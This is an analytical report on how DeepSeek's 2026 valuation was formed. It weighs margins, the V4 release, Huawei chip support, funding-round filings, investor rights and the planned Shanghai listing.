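DeepSeek also has low running costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, was 82.9 per cent on API sales in the first seven months of 2026. The margin for the whole company was 44.6 per cent, compared with 39 per cent at OpenAI in the first quarter. If nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue came from the API, the difference between its two margins amounts to about 180 million yuan, most of which was probably the cost of running the free chatbot. If DeepSeek keeps four-fifths of each extra yuan of API revenue, it can become profitable quickly once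 sales grow. Its losses were also small. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, five times as much as DeepSeek.

Investors might also have been paying for the team. According to genaiassembling, about ten of roughly 300 people had left, and 71 of the 86 people named on DeepSeek's first large language model paper were also named on its V4 report. Such a team would be expensive to assemble, but pay alone cannot justify a $50 billion valuation. Even if a rival gave all 300 people the $14.7 million a year that ByteDance reportedly offered Guo Daya, an extravagant assumption, four years' pay would cost $17.6 billion, which supports only the April price.

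The newsletter rejects the comparison with Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. It argues that DeepSeek is an infrastructure company trying to build advanced AI that does not depend on Nvidia, and that $50 billion undervalues it. This argument helps explain why a Chinese investor might prefer DeepSeek to a company with better sales. But the newsletter concedes that this leaves DeepSeek with no obvious comparison, and without one its reasoning would support $20 billion or $200 billion equally well.

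### V4 as a possible trigger

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on Friday 24 April, seven days after the first report of a $10 billion valuation and 12 days before the reports of $45 billion and $50 billion. The doubling to $20 billion came before the release, so the public reaction to V4 cannot have caused it. DeepSeek may have shown the model privately to investors, though no source reports this. Bloomberg's ambiguous $40 billion figure, if it was DeepSeek's valuation, also came before the release.

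Investors treated V4 as good for DeepSeek. Zhipu and MiniMax both fell by about 9 per cent that day, while the Hong Kong market rose slightly. DeepSeek then cut its prices, and on the following Monday Zhipu lost another 3.4 per cent and MiniMax 10 per cent, according to Invezz's *DeepSeek price slash fuels competition, hits Zhipu, Minimax* (2026). The two rivals together lost about $13 billion in market value over the two trading days. Even if investors thought all of that value had passed to DeepSeek, it would account for only about half of the rise in DeepSeek's valuation from $20 billion to $45 billion.

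Some of the fall was also short-lived. Bets against MiniMax dropped from more than 900,000 shares on 24 April to fewer than 200,000 on 28 April, and both stocks rose the next day, as GMT Eight's *Retreat of Short Sellers Opens Valuation Window for Hong Kong’s AI Leaders* (2026) reported. JPMorgan called the first day's fall an overreaction. It had a reason to say so because it was recommending both stocks, but its evidence is worth taking seriously.

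V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, came 14th with a score of 1456 on a public ranking of coding ability based on users' preferences. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was fifth with 1534, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was sixth with 1529. On the scale normally used for such rankings, the 78-point gap between V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 means that users would prefer V4 Pro about 39 per cent of the time. The two models' prices were almost the same, at $3.48 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output for V4 Pro and $3.50 for GLM-5.1. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices and with ‘full support’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's own technical report placed V4 three to six months behind the best American models.

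The prospective investor who praised DeepSeek's coding ability to the Financial Times also said that Zhipu and Moonshot expected their revenue to keep surging. No source directly links V4 to DeepSeek's valuation, but this comes closest. The reasoning appears to be that DeepSeek could have similar sales if it wanted them, which requires V4 only to be about as good as its rivals' models. V4 may have mattered mainly because it removed the fear that DeepSeek had fallen behind after more than a year without a major new model.

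That fear would have to have been severe to explain the whole increase after 23 April. Suppose investors thought DeepSeek would be worth $45 billion if V4 succeeded and $10 billion if it failed. A price of $20 billion just before the release would mean they gave V4 only a 29 per cent chance of success (0.29 × 45 + 0.71 × 10 ≈ 20). Investors seem unlikely to have been so pessimistic about the laboratory that had built R1. If they had given V4 an even chance, the price before the release would have been $27.5 billion, and its success would have added $17.5 billion.

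V4 stood out more for its compatibility with Huawei's chips than for its test results. Shares in SMIC, which makes the chips for Huawei, rose 10 per cent on the day of the release. Gordon writes that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's chips, but the Financial Times and JPMorgan mention only running the finished model on them. The Journal reported in the autumn that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for its most complex training. Even so, running a model of this size on Chinese chips was important to investors who worried about American export controls, and DeepSeek expected to cut V4 Pro's price once Huawei produced more chips.

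According to genaiassembling, this is what drew in the state's semiconductor fund, which could now present DeepSeek as part of the domestic chip industry. The fund's interest became public 12 days after the release, which fits that account. It had also financed SMIC, so it stood to gain if more companies used Huawei's chips. But JPMorgan expected a larger supply of domestic chips to benefit the whole Chinese industry, including Zhipu and MiniMax. DeepSeek had also published V4's technical methods, and JPMorgan noted that rivals had taken only four to six months to adopt a central technique from V3. That is a short lead for investors who would be unable to sell for five years.

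## How the reported price compares with the deals that followed

DeepSeek closed its first funding round in mid-June 2026 at a price near those reported in early May. Stock exchange filings by two small investors imply that the whole company was worth about 351 billion yuan ($52 billion) including the new money, or about 300 billion yuan ($44 billion) without it.

### The June deal

In early June, sources told Reuters that DeepSeek planned to have fewer than ten investors. Liang had committed 20 billion yuan, Tencent was considering 10 billion and CATL 5 billion. DeepSeek was also in final talks with the national AI fund, the games company NetEase and the online retailer JD.com. The sources said the terms could still change, but the final terms were little different. World Journal's *DeepSeek's second round adds 31 shareholders*, a Chinese-language article from November, puts the final total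 at about 51 billion yuan and gives the same amounts for Liang, Tencent and CATL. The other investors included the investment firms Monolith, Shixiang, Loyal Valley Capital and IDG Capital.

Most of the investors put their money in through Liang's partnership, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling. The exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder.

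### What the July filings imply

DeepSeek never published the price. The best evidence comes from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary put 40 million yuan into a fund run by Monolith. Reuters calculated on 16 July that the 2.9 billion yuan the fund paid for its stake implied a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. Korrun gave no valuation, but its notice on 17 July put its own share of DeepSeek at 0.0114 per cent. Dividing 40 million yuan by that percentage gives the same valuation, though rounding alone allows a range of 349 billion to 352 billion yuan.

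Caixin calls the figure a post-money valuation, and it very probably is. That requires the fund's percentage to count all the new shares, which it should, because the fund completed its investment on 15 July, about a month after the round closed. Reuters was more cautious because the filings do not show whether the funds bought new shares, existing shares or securities with different rights.

A second filing, Andon Health's *Announcement on Abnormal Stock Trading Fluctuations* (2026), reports that the medical-device maker invested 750 million yuan in DeepSeek through a different fund, Tianjin Shixiang. Reuters, which calls the company Jiuan Medical, gives its stake as about 0.21 per cent. That implies a valuation of about 357 billion yuan, or between 349 billion and 366 billion allowing for rounding. Two funds under different managers therefore seem to have paid the same price.

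Other accounts give higher valuations for the round. *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) put it at nearly $60 billion, or about 400 billion yuan. Guiji Guancha Pro's figures imply about 417.5 billion yuan, and Capacity's *DeepSeek eyes $74bn valuation in fresh funding round ahead of China IPO* (2026) gives a post-money valuation of around 450 billion yuan. The table shows the stake each fund would have received at these valuations.

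| Post-money valuation | Stake for 2.9 billion yuan | Stake for 750 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 350.88 billion yuan | 0.83 per cent | 0.21 per cent |
| 400 billion yuan | 0.73 per cent | 0.19 per cent |
| 417.5 billion yuan | 0.69 per cent | 0.18 per cent |
| 450 billion yuan | 0.64 per cent | 0.17 per cent |
| Stake actually reported | 0.83 per cent | 0.21 per cent |

Only the lowest valuation is consistent with the two funds' deals. Fund fees cannot explain the higher ones, because a fund that kept back some of its investors' money would have paid less for the same stake. If Monolith's fund had kept 2 per cent, for example, the implied valuation would fall to 344 billion yuan. The higher figures could be right only if other investors paid considerably more than these two funds, and no source reports that.

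The mistaken figure of nearly $60 billion probably comes from the top of the range that Reuters reported in June, before the terms were final. The 450 billion may be another confusion of units, since $45 billion is 450 *yi* dollars in Chinese. Guiji Guancha Pro's pre-money figure, 367.5 billion, is exactly 5 per cent more than 350 billion. It may include a fee or a middleman's mark-up, but this is only a guess.

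### How close the May reports came

Subtracting the 51 billion yuan of new money from the post-money valuation of 350.88 billion yuan leaves a pre-money valuation of about 300 billion yuan. At the exchange rate Reuters used in July, that is $44.3 billion, within 2 per cent of the $45 billion the Financial Times reported on 6 May. If the newspaper meant a post-money valuation, the final valuation was 15 per cent higher than the reported one.

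Reuters' figure of up to $50 billion fits the deal better as a post-money valuation. The deal's post-money valuation was 4 per cent above that maximum, while its pre-money valuation was 11 per cent below it. This makes it more likely that the two outlets were describing the same price, but the filings cannot prove it because the outlets' figures were already close.

Investors were also committing money soon after the May reports. According to Anhui Korrun's filing of 1 June, Monolith set up the company that would control its fund on 11 May, three days after The Information reported the 50-billion-yuan target. Korrun and the other partners signed their agreement on 29 May. They had promised 680 million yuan by then, and the fund had grown to 2.9 billion by July. The June filing does not name DeepSeek and describes the fund's purpose only as investing in AI-related companies. But it shows that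 investors signed contracts shortly after the early May reports. The price hardly moved in between, so it was probably not a bluff by the seller.

### How much money tested the price

Liang supplied about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan, so outsiders paid about 31 billion. If Liang overpaid, most of the overpayment came back to him through the shares he already had.

Suppose DeepSeek was worth only 200 billion yuan before the round, but everyone bought new shares at a pre-money valuation of 300 billion. Liang started with 89.5 per cent of the company. After the round, the company would be worth 251 billion yuan, including the new cash.

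| Holding | Value before the round, or money paid | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' new shares | 31.0 billion yuan | 22.2 billion | −8.8 billion |
| Liang's new shares | 20.0 billion | 14.3 billion | −5.7 billion |
| Liang's old shares | 179.0 billion | 192.0 billion | +13.0 billion |
| Other owners' old shares | 21.0 billion | 22.5 billion | +1.5 billion |

If the price was 50 per cent too high, Liang would lose 5.7 billion yuan on the new shares he bought for 20 billion, but he would come out 7.3 billion ahead overall, at the outside investors' expense. Even if he had been the only buyer, he would have lost less than 0.7 billion overall. His investment is therefore weak evidence that the price was right, though it shows that he thought the company could use the money, and he put a great deal of his own wealth at risk in its research.

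It is also possible that Liang's 20 billion yuan did not buy shares at the round's price. He increased DeepSeek's registered capital to 15 million yuan in April. According to World Journal, the second round raised it by about 21.1 per cent to 19.92 million in November, so it must have been about 16.45 million before that. If the first round accounts for the whole increase from 15 million to 16.45 million, its new shares made up 8.8 per cent of the company. At a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, those shares were worth 30.9 billion, almost exactly what the outsiders paid. Another 20 billion yuan of shares at the same price would have made up a further 5.7 per cent of the company.

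Liang may therefore have paid for the shares he received in April, or put money into the company without taking new shares. No source explains this. The calculation assumes that ownership follows registered capital, as it normally does in a Chinese company of this kind. If the calculation is right, outsiders in effect valued the existing shares at 320 billion yuan ($47 billion), including the 20 billion yuan Liang had added. Without any new cash, the business comes to about 300 billion yuan, and the Financial Times' figure of $45 billion lies between the two.

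The outsiders' 31 billion yuan is real evidence, but fewer of them judged the price independently than their number might suggest. Tencent and CATL supplied nearly half the money. Korrun's partners in the Monolith fund included By-Health, a vitamin and food supplement maker that had promised 130 million yuan. Under the fund's agreement, Monolith's side chose the investments and Korrun had no veto or seat on the investment committee, so these companies were trusting Monolith to judge the price.

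They also paid more than the headline price, because the fund charges management fees and its manager takes part of the profit once investors have their money back with a return of 8 per cent a year. Korrun therefore got somewhat less than the full benefit of a 0.0114 per cent stake for its 40 million yuan.

### What an investor without votes is paying for

A headline valuation treats all the shares as equally valuable. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) tested that assumption by using the legal filings of 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, to work out what each class of shares was worth. The most recent investors usually had rights that earlier shareholders lacked. In 32 per cent of the companies, these investors ranked ahead of every other investor for repayment, in 24 per cent they could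 block a stock market listing at a low price, and in 14 per cent they had a guaranteed return if the company listed.

These rights inflate the headline valuation. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sold for $1.9 billion or $100 million, and so is worth $1 billion on average. An investor buys 10 per cent of it, with the right to get its money back before anyone else is paid. The investor receives $190 million from the higher sale price, or the whole $100 million from the lower one, so the stake is worth $145 million on average. If the investor pays that much, the headline valuation is $1.45 billion, 45 per cent more than the company is worth.

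In the later version of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev find that the reported post-money valuations of 135 companies were on average 48 per cent above fair value, and more than 100 per cent above it at 14 of them. At fair value, almost half of the companies would no longer count as unicorns. The model assumes that the price of the newest shares is fair and uses it to value the other shares, so the results do not show that investors overpaid.

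DeepSeek's newest shareholders got fewer rights than the founder, which should make the headline valuation too low rather than too high. If the investor in the example has no right to be repaid first, and restrictions make its shares worth 20 per cent less than ordinary ones, it will pay only $80 million for 10 per cent of the company. The headline valuation is then $800 million, although the company is worth $1 billion.

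The ban on selling could have a large effect. An investor that buys at a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan and wants an extra 2 per cent a year for having its money locked up for five years would value the company at about 387 billion if it could sell freely. With an extra 5 per cent a year, the figure is about 448 billion. Both percentages are invented. The lack of voting rights probably matters less, because Liang kept about 82 per cent of DeepSeek and outsiders with less than 9 per cent between them could not have outvoted him.

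It is unclear whether DeepSeek was worth more than its headline valuation, because nobody has published the full terms. An investor without a vote can still have a right to be repaid first or to sell its shares back to the company, and any such right would inflate the headline valuation in the way Gornall and Strebulaev describe. The national AI fund kept its votes, so if it paid more per share than Tencent did, the difference would show how much the restrictions lowered the price, but no source gives the fund's price.

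The other problem is that DeepSeek chose a small number of buyers who were willing to accept its conditions. They were probably more optimistic than most investors, and some had business reasons to want a stake. The restrictions suggest that these buyers would have paid more for ordinary shares, but not that anyone would have paid 350 billion yuan for all of DeepSeek. The restrictions may well have offset some of the effect of the buyers' optimism on the price, but there is no good way to tell how much.

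### A higher price within a month

Monolith's fund completed its investment on 15 July at a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. The same day, Reuters reported that DeepSeek was planning another round at about 500 billion yuan. Jiang reported a similar valuation and specified that it was pre-money. At that valuation, the shares investors had just bought would be worth 42 per cent more.

DeepSeek suspended the talks later that month. Before the pause, it had sought to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, according to Fan and Li. The talks resumed in early August with a target of 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of around 500 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*. DeepSeek then raised the target to 80 billion yuan and later to about 100 billion, according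 to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a reprint of an October Bloomberg report.

In November, company registration records showed who had invested. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, China Telecom and many manufacturers and investment firms. It puts the sum raised, based on earlier reports, at about 105.5 billion yuan, and the post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

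| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | about 300 billion yuan | about 500 billion yuan |
| New money | about 51 billion | about 105.5 billion |
| Post-money valuation | about 351 billion | 605.5 billion by addition; 615.5 billion as published |

The second round was reported as raising 105.5 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion and a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion, but the first two figures add up to 605.5 billion. Either that is the correct post-money valuation, or the pre-money valuation was 510 billion. The registry data support the lower total. At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion, the round should increase the registered capital by 21.1 per cent, which is the increase World Journal reports. At 510 billion, the increase would be 20.7 per cent. The difference between the percentages is small, but 615.5 billion looks like a mistake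 that several outlets repeated.

Comparing the first round's 351 billion yuan with the later 615.5 billion would give a rise of 75 per cent instead of 42, because the second figure includes the new investors' cash.

### Whether the May price was too low

The price rose by 42 per cent within a month, which suggests that DeepSeek could have charged more in the first round. One of Jiang's sources attributed the rise to the first round having been open only to a few selected backers, while others still wanted to invest. The second round brought in 31 new partners and about 105.5 billion yuan, more than three times what outsiders had paid in the first.

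Investors in the second round had to accept similar conditions. World Journal reports that most still got no voting rights, had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information. Some state-owned investors stayed out because they would not enter the partnership structure. So the higher price does not seem to have come from better rights, although no source reports whether the new investors also accepted a five-year ban on selling.

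Several of the original investors bought again. Tencent and the CATL funds each supplied about 10 billion yuan, or 9.6 per cent of the new money. Tencent had spent the same amount in June for about 2.9 per cent of DeepSeek, but in the second round it received only about 1.7 per cent. Monolith supplied about 7.6 billion yuan, up from 2.9 billion in the first round.

These repeat purchases are stronger evidence than a rise in price alone, since the investors paid in cash. But existing shareholders also gain from a high price. Korrun, for instance, records its stake at fair value, so an increase in DeepSeek's valuation can raise its reported profit. At the second round's price, Korrun's 40 million yuan investment was worth about 57 million yuan before the fund's fees.

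The company had also changed by the time investors agreed to pay 500 billion yuan. Revenue was growing quickly, and the first round had brought in cash and well-known backers. DeepSeek had also started preparing for a stock market listing, which would give investors a public price much sooner than they could have expected in May. Some of the 42 per cent therefore reflects news that came after the first price was set. Because all this happened within weeks, its effect can't be separated from that of the demand left over from the first round.

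Another reason for caution is how the stock market reacted in July to news of Korrun's and Andon's stakes in DeepSeek. Korrun's shares outperformed the market by more than 30 per cent over three trading days, and Andon's by more than 20 per cent over two. Korrun, a luggage company, owned only about 1/9,000 of DeepSeek and warned its shareholders that it might lose the whole investment. People bought its shares because they were one of the few ways to own a little of DeepSeek. This is good evidence of unmet demand, but it gives little reason to think buyers were judging the price carefully. Similar excitement may have affected both of DeepSeek's rounds.

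### Rivals' shares in the autumn

The Straits Times reported that shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell in September after DeepSeek released a new model, V4.1 Flash. But DeepSeek's pre-money valuation held steady.

Those two companies were a poor guide to DeepSeek's value after the fall, because DeepSeek had caused it by releasing a model that threatened their sales. The same thing had happened in April with V4. An investor who relied only on the comparison should have wanted to pay less for DeepSeek, even though the release was good news for its business.

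The steady valuation is only weak evidence that investors' opinions had not changed, because the two sides in a private round can agree on a price in July and still use it in October even if they no longer think it is right. Investors who thought 500 billion yuan was too much would probably have dropped out or offered smaller amounts before the valuation changed. DeepSeek instead found twice the money it first asked for, so most investors evidently still thought the price acceptable.

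The later deals show that the reported figures were accurate and that more buyers would soon pay a higher price. They do not show that DeepSeek was worth $45 billion or $50 billion in May, or that it will earn enough to repay its investors. Buyers in both rounds relied on similar forecasts, so if those forecasts were too optimistic in May, buyers in the second round made the same mistake and invested more money.

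### The planned Shanghai listing

A stock market listing would let many more investors judge the price. Reuters reported in July that DeepSeek had begun early preparations to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a section of the exchange for technology companies, and aimed to apply before the end of 2026. By October it was hoping to list early in 2027, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in Mint. It had hired a chief financial officer, the former venture capitalist Yan Wentao, and chosen the state-owned bank Citic Securities to advise it. In late November, World Journal reported that the listing process was still planned to start at the end of the year.

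Citic is an adviser, but it would also gain from a high listing price because one of its entities supplied about 7.7 per cent of the second round, or roughly 8 billion yuan. The price could also be misleading at first if only a small part of the company trades, as happened with Zhipu. If the five-year ban on selling continues after the listing, most investors who bought in June 2026 will have to wait until 2031 to sell, whatever the shares fetch in Shanghai in 2027.
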